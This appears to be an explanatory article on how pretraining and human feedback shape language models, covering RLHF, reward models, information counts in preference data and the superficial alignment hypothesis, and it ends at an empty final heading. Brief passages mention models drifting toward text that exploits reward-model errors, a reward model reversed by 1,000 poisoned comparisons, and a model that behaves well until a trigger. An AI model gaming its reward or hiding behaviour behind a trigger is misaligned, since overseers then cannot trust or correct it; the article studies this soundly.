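# What Human Feedback Adds to a Pretrained Language Model

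## What do pretraining and human feedback each give a model, and how is information counted?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and nobody grades what it produces. During post-training, which is everything after that, developers turn this pretrained model (or base model) into one that answers questions and follows instructions. People have traditionally supplied much of the data for post-training. Some write example answers, and others compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The best-known way to use these comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which most people first encountered through ChatGPT.

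The pretraining text already contains a lot of information about what people want, in reviews, complaints, teachers' corrections and arguments about manners. A model that has learned from this text could probably guess many of the raters' judgments, so it is unclear how much the raters add. Some judgments may give the model information it lacked, while others only select among behaviors it already has.

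### One request through every stage

A user who typed "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old" into GPT-3, OpenAI's large pretrained model of the time, might well have got back more phrases of the same kind and no explanation, as Fortune (2022) reported. The way pretraining works makes this unsurprising. The model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the ones before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product

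p(passage) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

and training adjusts the model so that real passages become more probable. On the web, a line that reads like a homework prompt often sits in a list of homework prompts, so another prompt is a perfectly good continuation. Helpfulness does not enter the calculation. None of this means that GPT-3 lacked the facts about Apollo 11, or had never met prose for small children.

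Next, the model trains on example answers. A person writes a good reply to the moon request, perhaps four short sentences about a big rocket and puffy suits, and the model learns from it. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, that the objective is still next-token prediction. Developers change the data, and they usually don't train the model to predict the user's request, so that it learns to write replies and not requests. The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. They hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 requests at this stage.

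The model now answers the moon request, though perhaps not very well. Ideal answers are slow and expensive to write, and tone, politeness and creativity are hard to capture in a single correct reply. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one. So the model generates two replies. In reply A, the child reads that some brave people flew to the moon in a rocket, walked around, picked up rocks and came home. Reply B describes the separation of the lunar module and its powered descent. A rater picks A. This choice, called a preference comparison, is all the rater contributes, since the model wrote both replies.

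A reward model turns many such choices into a score. It is usually a language model whose last layer developers have swapped for one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for request x and answer y. The Bradley-Terry model links scores to choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1.1 for A gives 0.75, and a lead of about 1.73 gives 0.85. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, as Liu and colleagues note, so adding ten points to every answer would change no prediction. A single comparison also carries no precise information about how strongly the rater felt, because the choice of A looks the same whether B seemed a little dry or completely useless. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*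 (2023) treats this limitation as fundamental.

In the last stage the model writes answers to fresh requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 requests for this, with no human labels on any of them. The algorithm tries to maximize

average of r(x, y) − τ × KL(p_new, p_old)

where p_old is the model before this stage, p_new is the model in training, and KL divergence measures how far the second has moved from the first. The number τ sets the price of moving. Without that price the model tends to drift toward text that exploits errors in the reward model. The ideal solution has a simple form, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used as a yardstick in early experiments:

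p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/τ)

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. Replies like A become common and replies like B become rare, but an answer with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues added a few well-chosen examples to the start of GPT-3's prompt, the figure fell to 71%. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so GPT-3 could already do at least part of what the raters preferred. Post-training has since expanded to include a lot of reinforcement learning in which a program, rather than a person, checks whether an answer is right.

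### A new fact, a new skill or a choice

Feedback could add a new fact, meaning something about the world that the pretrained model could not state under any prompt. For example, a contractor might write an example answer about a lunar mission that flew after the training text ended. Preference comparisons are poorly suited to adding facts, because at most they indicate which of two existing statements is right.

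Human feedback could also add a new skill, meaning something the pretrained model cannot do reliably with any prompt. If GPT-3 could keep to a six-year-old's vocabulary for only a sentence or two, and then learned through practice and scoring to do so for a whole explanation, it would have gained a new skill.

Feedback could instead select among behaviors the model already produces with noticeable probability. The preference for A over B seems to be an example, since the model wrote both.

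Lambert illustrates the difference between a fact and a choice with two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both outputs contain the fact, but they differ in what surrounds it and where the text ends.

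InstructGPT provides less direct evidence. More than 96% of its post-training data was in English, yet it sometimes followed instructions in other languages. English-speaking contractors ranking mostly English answers are very unlikely to have taught it those languages. It seems more likely that the model had already learned them, and that the contractors' feedback changed how it responds to requests in general.

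OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) draws a similar conclusion. It says the process "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. The small amount of training suggests this but doesn't prove it, since a single sentence can contain a new fact. Researchers later named a stronger version of this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. Lambert accepts the general idea for light post-training but expects it to fail for frontier models, where reinforcement learning uses a growing share of compute.

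The distinction between a skill and a choice is also blurry. Under the reweighting formula, training can select a behavior that appears once in ten million samples, but in practice a training run might never sample it.

### Entropy and mutual information

Sorting feedback into kinds leaves open how much of it there is. Information theory supplies a unit for that, the bit. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so an even chance carries one bit, a one-in-four chance carries two, and a certainty carries none. Entropy is the average surprise over all outcomes:

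H(Y) = sum over outcomes y of p(y) × log₂(1/p(y))

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.75 to the rater picking answer A over answer B. Three times in four the rater picks A, which carries 0.415 bits of information, and one time in four the rater picks B, which carries 2 bits. The average, called the entropy, is 0.81 bits. This assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that when it assigns an answer a 75% probability, the rater picks that answer 75% of the time. At a probability of 0.99, the entropy is only 0.08 bits.

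Entropy measures uncertainty, and not all uncertainty is something one can learn away. Some of it is the rater's own wavering. Conditional mutual information separates the two. Let Y be the rater's choice, x the request with its two answers, M everything the pretrained model already contains, and θ the rater's standards, in whatever detail would help to predict the choices. Then

I(Y; θ | x, M) = H(Y | x, M) − H(Y | x, M, θ)

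The first term is the model's uncertainty about the rater's choice. The second is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the rater's standards completely. The difference is how much a choice can reveal about those standards beyond what the model could already infer. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) used the same difference to decide which question to ask next.

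*Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) models a person as a noisy channel. Each question has a "true" answer, the one that fits the person's preferences, but noise sometimes changes the answer we observe. Under the paper's assumptions, an observed choice gives exactly as many bits about the person's preferences as about the true answer to that question.

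A two-way comparison can carry at most one bit, because the first term peaks at one bit, when the model gives each reply a 50% chance of being chosen, and the second term cannot go below zero. Real comparisons carry less. If reply B were gibberish, the model would already expect the rater to choose A and would learn almost nothing from the choice. If A and B were nearly identical, the model would be unsure, but the rater's choice would be nearly random, so the model would again learn little. Houlsby and colleagues therefore look for questions where the model is unsure of the answer overall, but would be confident if it assumed any particular guess about the person's standards was right.

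Richer feedback formats can carry more information. A pick among four answers carries up to 2 bits, a rating from 1 to 10 up to 3.3 bits, and a written critique far more. Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 but dropped them because good labelers used the scale differently from one another and their scores drifted as the model changed. In tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as ratings.

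### How inconsistent raters are

The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group that had produced no training data agreed on 77.3%. Ziegler and colleagues' labelers chose among four answers, so chance agreement would be 25%. They picked the same answer 38% of the time when judging how positive a text was and 46% of the time for summaries. Agreement depends on the procedure as well as the people. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons.

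Two people can disagree because their tastes differ, so asking the same person repeatedly is a better test of noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeated questions in two public datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. One rater scored an identical exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. When the same person rated pairs of very similar items, the scores differed by 15 points or more in 19.9% of cases in one dataset and 35.7% in the other. These figures do not convert directly into bits, because a 15-point difference in ratings need not change the result of a comparison. But they make it hard to treat a rater as a fixed standard that a model could learn to predict perfectly.

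### A worked example

Suppose that, before any feedback, a calibrated model predicts a rater's choices with probability 0.75. Suppose also that a predictor with complete information about the rater's standards would reach 0.85, because the rater strays from those standards 15% of the time.

| Quantity | Probability | Bits per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The model's uncertainty about the choice | 0.75 | 0.81 |
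| Noise that no predictor could remove | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| What remains to be learned | | about 0.20 |

At 0.20 bits each, 100,000 comparisons supply at most about 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes, roughly a page of plain text.

The gap is small because the model is mostly right already. For the two probabilities to be consistent, the model's guess must match the rater's standards in six out of seven comparisons (0.85 × 6/7 + 0.15 × 1/7 = 0.75). The model only has to learn which comparisons it gets wrong. A worse starting model has more to gain. At 0.65 the gap would be 0.32 bits, and a model that guessed at random could learn 0.39 bits, with most of each bit still lost to the rater's noise.

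The 0.85 is realistic, because two raters who each follow a shared standard 85% of the time, and make errors independently, would agree on 74.5% of comparisons, which is between the two InstructGPT figures. The 0.75 is more of a guess. For comparison, the InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of raters whose comparisons they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other raters 69.6% of the time.

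### Why the total is an upper bound

Multiplying 0.20 by 100,000 treats every comparison as news. But if the rater prefers simple words for children, the moon comparison already hints at it, and later comparisons about dinosaurs and rainbows mostly repeat the hint. As the model learns, its predictions climb from 0.75 toward 0.85 and each new choice has less left to reveal. Provided the rater's slips are independent of one another,

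I(Y₁, …, Yₙ; θ) ≤ I(Y₁; θ) + … + I(Yₙ; θ)

with everything conditional on the questions and the pretrained model, as before. In an extreme case, where the only unknown was whether the rater likes short or long answers equally often among raters of this type, the whole set of 100,000 comparisons could supply no more than a single bit.

The pairwise comparisons in the InstructGPT data carry overlapping information. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each request, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. Nine answers have only 362,880 possible orders, so a strict ranking can hold at most 18.5 bits, rather than the 36 bits that 36 independent comparisons could hold. The overlap also affected training. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons together as if they were separate data points, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to process all the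 comparisons from one request together.

Overlap across requests is harder to see, but one early result is consistent with it. Ziegler and colleagues trained models to continue stories in a positive or a vividly descriptive style, using either 5,000 or 20,000 human choices. Raters found the two versions about equally good, splitting 48 to 52 and 47 to 53. The extra 15,000 choices may have repeated what the first 5,000 conveyed, but a weakness in the training could also have produced the tie. Training doesn't necessarily extract all the information in the labels, and the bound doesn't show how much of it a given method will use.

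### What a bit can do

The 20,000 bits include information about the raters as well as about which answers are good. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters were also more lenient, scoring harmful content about 13 points lower on average than consistent raters did. A model can learn this kind of bias, and the bit count includes it like any other information. Removing the noisier raters may not fix this. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, attempts to filter the data generally made the reward model less accurate, as one might expect if even a noisy choice carries a fraction of a bit.

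The number of bits also doesn't measure importance. The sign of the reward is one bit, but a bug that flipped it in Ziegler and colleagues' code reversed the effect of thousands of human judgments, so the model sought what raters disliked. The same bug flipped the sign of the KL penalty, which kept the text fluent. Raters had been told to mark sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers described the result as "maximally bad output".

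Very little data can also reverse a reward model's preferences. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a leading reward model trained further on just 1,000 harmful comparisons, all from one domain, came to prefer the wrong answers in seven other domains too. A thousand comparisons hold at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes.

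## Does alignment teach only style and format?

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) gives the best-known statement of the idea that feedback mostly selects among behaviors a model already has. Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment here means training on example answers and RLHF. A pretrained model can write in any format it learned from the web. For example, GPT-3 might respond to a question about the moon landing with a list of homework prompts. If the hypothesis is right, alignment mainly teaches the model to pick the format in which a helpful answer follows the question.

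The researchers reasoned that if alignment is largely about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model "sufficiently", a prediction they could test.

### The LIMA experiment

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 requests with good answers. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied requests but a uniform style of answer, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or in the first person. They then trained LLaMA 65B, a pretrained model from Meta, on these examples without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning, and called the result LIMA, for "Less Is More for Alignment".

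Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new requests with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than that of GPT-4, the leading model at the time, in 43% of cases, Google's Bard in 58%, and DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a copy of LLaMA 65B trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples.

When the researchers trained a smaller LLaMA model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT's grades for its helpfulness stayed flat. Filtering the training answers for quality and style raised the grades by half a point on a six-point scale.

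The paper's best evidence may be a small test of conversation. None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was a dialogue, yet the model could hold a conversation of sorts, failing on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 dialogues to the training data, it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty dialogues are very unlikely to have taught the model to converse from scratch.

### Why the small dataset is weaker evidence than it looks

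The 43% figure includes ties, so the crowd workers preferred GPT-4 outright in the other 57% of cases. LIMA and GPT-4 also had different pretraining, so it is hard to tell whether the result comes from pretraining or alignment. The comparison with Alpaca holds the pretrained model constant, but it mostly shows that training on 1,000 carefully prepared examples can produce a better model than training on 52,000 less carefully prepared ones.

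LIMA's thousand examples are also a lot of text, about 750,000 tokens, or roughly the length of *War and Peace*. LIMA used no reward model, but a lot of human judgment went into choosing those examples. Each Stack Exchange answer was the top answer to its question, with a score of at least 10 from the site's users, and wikiHow's moderators had gone over the how-to articles.

The bigger problem is that raters may reward style. Lambert notes that average users often like longer, more complete answers, which can feel more thorough and trustworthy to someone judging quickly. If raters mostly respond to style, teaching style will look sufficient in any experiment that relies on their ratings, even if alignment can teach more than that.

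One of LIMA's sample conversations shows that a model can write fluently while getting a fact wrong. Playing a scientist with a time machine, the model says it would go back to see Neil Armstrong take his first step on the Moon. Later in the conversation, it says just as fluently that Buzz Aldrin stepped out first and Armstrong followed.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) compared two copies of the pretrained Llama 3 8B, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA-trained copy got 14.7% right and the math-trained copy got 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared the two sets of answers under the same instructions as LIMA's raters, it preferred the LIMA-trained copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the math-trained copy's 0.24% of the time.

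A person who checked the arithmetic might have chosen differently from GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with their crowd workers 78% of the time, nearly as often as two crowd workers agreed with each other (82%), but they measured this on general requests. GPT-4o also doesn't always favor style over accuracy. On questions that require combining two facts, it preferred the more accurate model by 57% to 20%.

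Answer length may explain some of LIMA's success. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (2025) recounts that earlier researchers trained on the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca and reported better results than with LIMA's hand-picked set. The paper compares the two sets under a range of training settings, because researchers often choose these settings arbitrarily and the choice can affect which dataset looks better.

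*The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a forum post about the study, objects that Zhou and colleagues ran no benchmark tests and never said what "sufficiently" means. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive requests, which may or may not count as sufficient. In one failure, it advised a user on drugging a neighbor's barking dog. The post also argues that a small set of good answers is equally consistent with an honest writer and a deceptive one who behaves well until some trigger. If so, the examples can't determine which one the model will imitate.

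### Comparing the models token by token

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked at where an aligned model's answer departs from what the base model would have written, whereas preference tests compare finished answers. They had the aligned model write a reply, always using its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the reply so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the aligned model had chosen. They called the position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

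Across 1,000 requests, the base version of Llama 2 7B ranked 77.7% of the chat version's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Across three pairs of base and aligned models, only 5% to 8% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. These were mostly words such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "cannot", which organize an answer or begin a refusal. In a reply about a dog breed, the base model already ranked "Chihuahua" first. The models differed most at the beginning of a reply and less as it went on.

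This is more direct evidence than LIMA's, but the percentages overstate how similar the two models are. The base model always continues text that the aligned model has written, so it never has to start a reply. It can continue "Thank you for asking! The" with a good answer, but without that opening it might repeat the question.

Counting tokens also treats them all as equally important, but a single shifted token, such as "cannot", can turn an answer into a refusal. Llama 2 7B's chat version wrote about 247 words per reply, so with 7.8% of tokens shifted, each reply has roughly 25 of them.

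Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same results with a prompt instead of training. Their method, URIAL, begins each request with 671 words that describe a helpful and honest assistant and then give three example exchanges. The first exchange is about renewable energy and the second is about questioning a suspect. In the third, the assistant declines to help torture a friend who stole money. The first two answers open with a greeting and set out numbered points. GPT-4 scored the results from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, while ChatGPT scored safety.

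Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template for the request. URIAL raised this to 4.33, close to the chat version's 4.47. With stronger base models, the prompt slightly outperformed the developers' own post-training, scoring 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama 2 70B and 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral 7B. Much of the improvement seems to depend on the style of the examples, since a prompt with plainly written examples raised Llama 2 7B to only 3.18.

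Like the prompt that improved GPT-3's answers, URIAL could only elicit abilities the base model already had. The scores are harder to interpret. Llama 2 7B's factuality score rose from 3.14 to 4.16, although the three examples had little to do with most of the questions. The prompt may have helped the model use facts it had learned in pretraining, or GPT-4 may have rated polished answers as more accurate than they were. Lin and colleagues restyled the examples because people often disliked plain answers that contained no factual errors. They also say that coding, math and multi-step tasks with tools may still require training.

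### Tests with right and wrong answers

Raghavendra and colleagues therefore turned to tasks where a program or an answer key can decide who is right. They trained models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000, in math, coding, instruction following and questions that combine several facts. Accuracy kept rising, roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

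where P is accuracy, D is the number of examples, and b depends on the model and task. Every doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor. If b were 5, for example, the factor would be 1.15, and a 16-fold increase in data would take a model from 20% to about 35%. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the law has to break down eventually.

LIMA's helpfulness grades had stayed flat when the training data grew 16-fold. Both results can be true, because Zhou and colleagues added forum answers and graded helpfulness, while Raghavendra and colleagues added examples of a task and tested that task. Once a model has learned the style of a helpful answer, more forum answers may do little to improve that style, even as more worked solutions keep improving the model's math.

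The researchers had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes on math and multi-fact questions to find out what the extra examples were teaching. Most formatting errors disappeared within the first 100 examples, which fits the hypothesis, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the number of examples grew. A model trained on 100 examples could therefore look fully trained to someone who skimmed its answers, while still getting many of them wrong.

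The same study tested whether post-training can add facts. The researchers collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended. One was that Miley Cyrus had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. For this event, the direct question was which artist had the most streamed song, and the two-step question was who that artist's father was. The researchers trained two models on the events: the pretrained model, and a copy that had first been trained on multi-step questions about older facts.

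| | Direct questions right | Two-step questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, before the events | 8% | 12% |
| Practiced copy, before the events | 32% | 27% |
| Pretrained model, after the events | 65% | 37% |
| Practiced copy, after the events | 81% | 55% |

The direct questions were in the training data, so scores on them partly measure memorization. The two-step questions better test whether the models could use what they had learned, and both models improved on them. The table also contains some evidence for elicitation. Practice alone raised the score on direct questions from 8% to 32%, even though the practice data included none of the news events. The copy must have made better use of what it already knew, or guessed better.

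These results don't show that ordinary post-training adds many facts. Zhou and colleagues had written that models learn their knowledge "almost entirely" in pretraining, which is compatible with a model later learning facts from 100 news stories. Raghavendra and colleagues tested the stronger claim that models learn it *entirely* in pretraining. They also trained only on example answers, without RLHF, and example answers convey far more information than preference comparisons do.

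### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, asked how much of alignment is superficial, and first gave the word a definition. A language model's inner layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, h. The output layer, a grid of numbers W, converts h into a score for every possible next token:

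scores = W × h

Chen and colleagues count knowledge as superficial if a change to W alone can supply it. Such a change can alter the model's choice of words but not how its inner layers process the text.

To measure this, they froze a base model's inner layers and added an adjustable grid, ΔW, to its output layer:

scores = (W + ΔW) × h

They trained ΔW to bring the base model's predictions close to those of Llama 2 Chat, the aligned model, by minimizing the KL divergence between the two. Then they compared the adjusted model with the base model and with Llama 2 Chat.

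| Test and model size | Base model | With new output layer | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful replies (AdvBench), 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Most harmful replies (AdvBench), 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| True and informative (TruthfulQA), 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| True and informative (TruthfulQA), 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Math problems right (GSM8K), 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Math problems right (GSM8K), 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |

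The new output layer recovered all of alignment's gain on safety, and toxicity scores also fell to zero. Across the two sizes, it recovered 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and 58% of the gain on math. Math also lagged in other model families, with about 25% of the gain recovered for Mistral 7B and 38% for Qwen 3B. On safety, recovery was complete for Qwen and nearly complete for Mistral.

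In one of the math problems, someone buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model ignored the quantities and added the three prices to get $203. With the new output layer, it worked step by step and found the right subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894 instead of $694. Llama 2 Chat got the total right. The change of style fixed the method but left one wrong digit in the total. A count of shifted tokens would weight that digit the same as a "Thank you", even though the digit made the answer wrong.

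Although the output layer is shallow, it contains about 131 million numbers in Llama 2 7B, and Chen and colleagues trained the changes to it on questions from the same four benchmarks. Training on LIMA's 1,000 examples did much less. It brought Llama 2 7B's math score to only 5.8% and raised its rate of harmful replies from 66% to 84%. These results weaken the case for the corollary, although LIMA's data included just 13 examples on safety.

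The safety result shows where in the network the change can be made, but not where the information came from. The adjusted model learned what to refuse by copying Llama 2 Chat, which had learned this partly from human feedback. A change that is superficial in this sense can still contain human judgments that the base model couldn't have predicted.

Superficial changes can still be important. Chen and colleagues retrained Llama 2 7B Chat on a small dataset meant to alter its identity, and its rate of harmful replies rose from 0% to 96%. They then attached a linear layer extracted from the model before this retraining, and the rate fell to 8%.

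### Newer models

Later results on small datasets are mixed. *LIMI* (2025) applies LIMA's approach to agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. Training GLM-4.5 on 78 chosen examples gave an average score of 73.5% on AgencyBench, compared with 47.8% after training on 10,000 examples from another dataset. But GLM-4.5 had already been through extensive post-training, so the 78 examples may have drawn on skills it learned there rather than in pretraining.

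*RAISE* (2025), which introduces a way to select training examples automatically, includes a test that is less favorable to the hypothesis. It used Llama 3.1 8B and the carefully assembled data behind Tülu 3. With 1% of the data, no selection method did better than training on all of it, but with 5%, the two best methods did slightly better. The paper suggests that selection helps less when most of the examples are already good, which would explain why 1,000 careful examples compared so well with Alpaca. Still, the fact that 5% of the data was enough gives the hypothesis some support.

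### What the two sides mean by knowledge and capability

Part of the disagreement is real. As Zhou and colleagues worded it, the hypothesis covers capabilities as well as knowledge, and solving math problems is surely a capability. A model trained on LIMA's data solved 14.7% of the problems, while one trained on the same number of math solutions solved 46.5%. Either LIMA's examples were not sufficient, or the word "sufficiently" in their paper applied only to chat.

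Other parts of the disagreement depend on definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that supporters and critics have talked past each other because the hypothesis lacks a precise definition, and it proposes one based on the length of a program. Lin and colleagues mostly use "knowledge" to mean stored facts, such as the name of a dog breed. Raghavendra and colleagues also include the ability to use a fact in a further step of reasoning. Chen and colleagues count both a polite opening and a refusal as knowledge. Someone could accept all three sets of results and still believe that models learn nearly all their facts in pretraining.

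"Capability" is even harder to define. Suppose a pretrained model solves a certain kind of problem in 1 attempt out of 20, and in 10 out of 20 after training. A defender of the hypothesis can say that the model had the capability all along and training made it reliable, while a critic can reply that a model that fails 19 times out of 20 doesn't have the capability in any useful sense. Benchmarks that take one answer per question would show a rise from 5% to 50% whichever view is right, though sampling many answers from the pretrained model can help to decide between them.

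Style and reasoning also overlap. Writing out the steps of a calculation is a format, and it makes the calculation more likely to come out right. That is probably why the new output layer more than tripled Llama 2 7B's math score without changing the inner layers. Prompting with URIAL also raised Llama 2 13B's score from 6.6% to 17.7%, over 40% of what full alignment achieved. So a higher math score doesn't by itself show that training taught the model any math. But the remaining gap is hard to attribute to format, at least to the extent that a prompt or a new output layer can capture format.

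Lambert rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis but has defended a similar view. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an early 2025 post on Interconnects, he compares a pretrained model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team starts the season with. The team can make the car much faster over the year without replacing either. His group had raised OLMoE Instruct's average score from 35 to 48 by improving post-training while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged.

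Lambert thinks Zhou and colleagues were right that a few examples can change a model a great deal, but wrong to conclude that the change is mainly one of style. Reinforcement learning on math problems can teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning, which raises its scores on many reasoning tests. He counts this as elicitation too. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can achieve more than training on millions of worked solutions, which makes more sense if it strengthens habits the model picked up in pretraining. Lambert accepts Raghavendra and colleagues' evidence that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and often safer to assume that the model encountered it in pretraining.

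## How few bits does it take to adapt a pretrained model?

People who disagree about whether a pretrained model already has a capability can still agree on how much someone has to add before the model performs well. If a short prompt is enough, very little was missing. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues measure this amount as the length in bits of a computer program, which puts prompts, training examples and weight changes on a single scale.

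### Task complexity

A task here consists of a distribution of inputs, such as grade-school math problems, and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score is its average over inputs from that distribution. The complexity of a task T at score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score:

C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The program has to be self-contained. To solve 90% of grade-school problems, it would need to include everything required to read English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. Conditional complexity instead lets the program use a model's weights, θ, free of charge:

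C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task:

I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

For example, if the shortest standalone program took 10 billion bits and the shortest program with access to the model took 5,000 bits, the model would contain nearly all of the 10 billion bits.

These definitions extend Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Unlike a string, a task can have infinitely many inputs, and a program can do it partly right. A task therefore has a complexity for each score, and reaching a higher score never takes fewer bits than reaching a lower one.

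In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex on their own but need only a short program given a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to set a cutoff for program length or score, so they plot the whole curve relating the two.

The researchers can estimate only one side of the difference, because nobody knows how to find the shortest math program that works without being given a language model. Storing the model inside the program gives an upper limit on the length, but for a model with 32 billion 16-bit weights, that limit is 512 billion bits, or about a fifth less with ordinary file compression. As a rough substitute, they applied their methods to a copy of Olmo3-7B with random weights. It never scored above 1.1% on the GSM8K math problems, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%.

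### Three ways to write a short program

No algorithm can compute task complexity in general, so the researchers built working programs and measured their length. If a program reaches a given score, the complexity at that score is at most the program's length. They counted the Python script and any data or weights it loads, but not Python itself or its libraries.

They tried three kinds of program. The first stores a compressed prompt and places it before each question. The second stores compressed training examples, trains the model on them and then answers the questions. The third stores an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the program attaches to the model. Most adapters use 16 bits per number, but one variant learns how precisely to store each number.

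The compression uses the model's own predictions. If the model gives a token probability p, arithmetic coding can store that token in about log₂(1/p) bits, so a worked solution that the model predicts well takes few bits. In the programs that train on examples, the partly trained model decompresses each new batch, so later examples take fewer bits as the model learns what they have in common with earlier ones.

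For Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, prompts work best at the shortest lengths but bring only modest gains. Training on a subset of examples works best at medium lengths, and adapters work best at the longest. This pattern varies somewhat with the model and task.

### How short the programs were

Without adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3-7B and Olmo3-32B, scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A 4,358-bit (545-byte) program raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's English-French translation from 22.63 to 34.43 BLEU, a score based on overlap with reference translations. Instruction following took more bits, with all three models needing slightly over 10⁷ bits (1.25 megabytes) to reach their best scores on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow rules that software can check.

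Most of each short program is Python code. The script that runs a model with no adaptation takes 2,952 bits, so the 72.2% program is 1,406 bits longer, or about 176 bytes. At 0.20 bits per comparison, as in the earlier example, about 7,000 preference comparisons could in principle supply that much.

Some of this first jump may come from format, which Raghavendra and colleagues found models can learn from few examples. A pretrained model can lose points by continuing past the answer or stating it in a form the checker doesn't recognize. Further gains took far more bits. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times the length of the 72.2% program.

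### Before and after post-training
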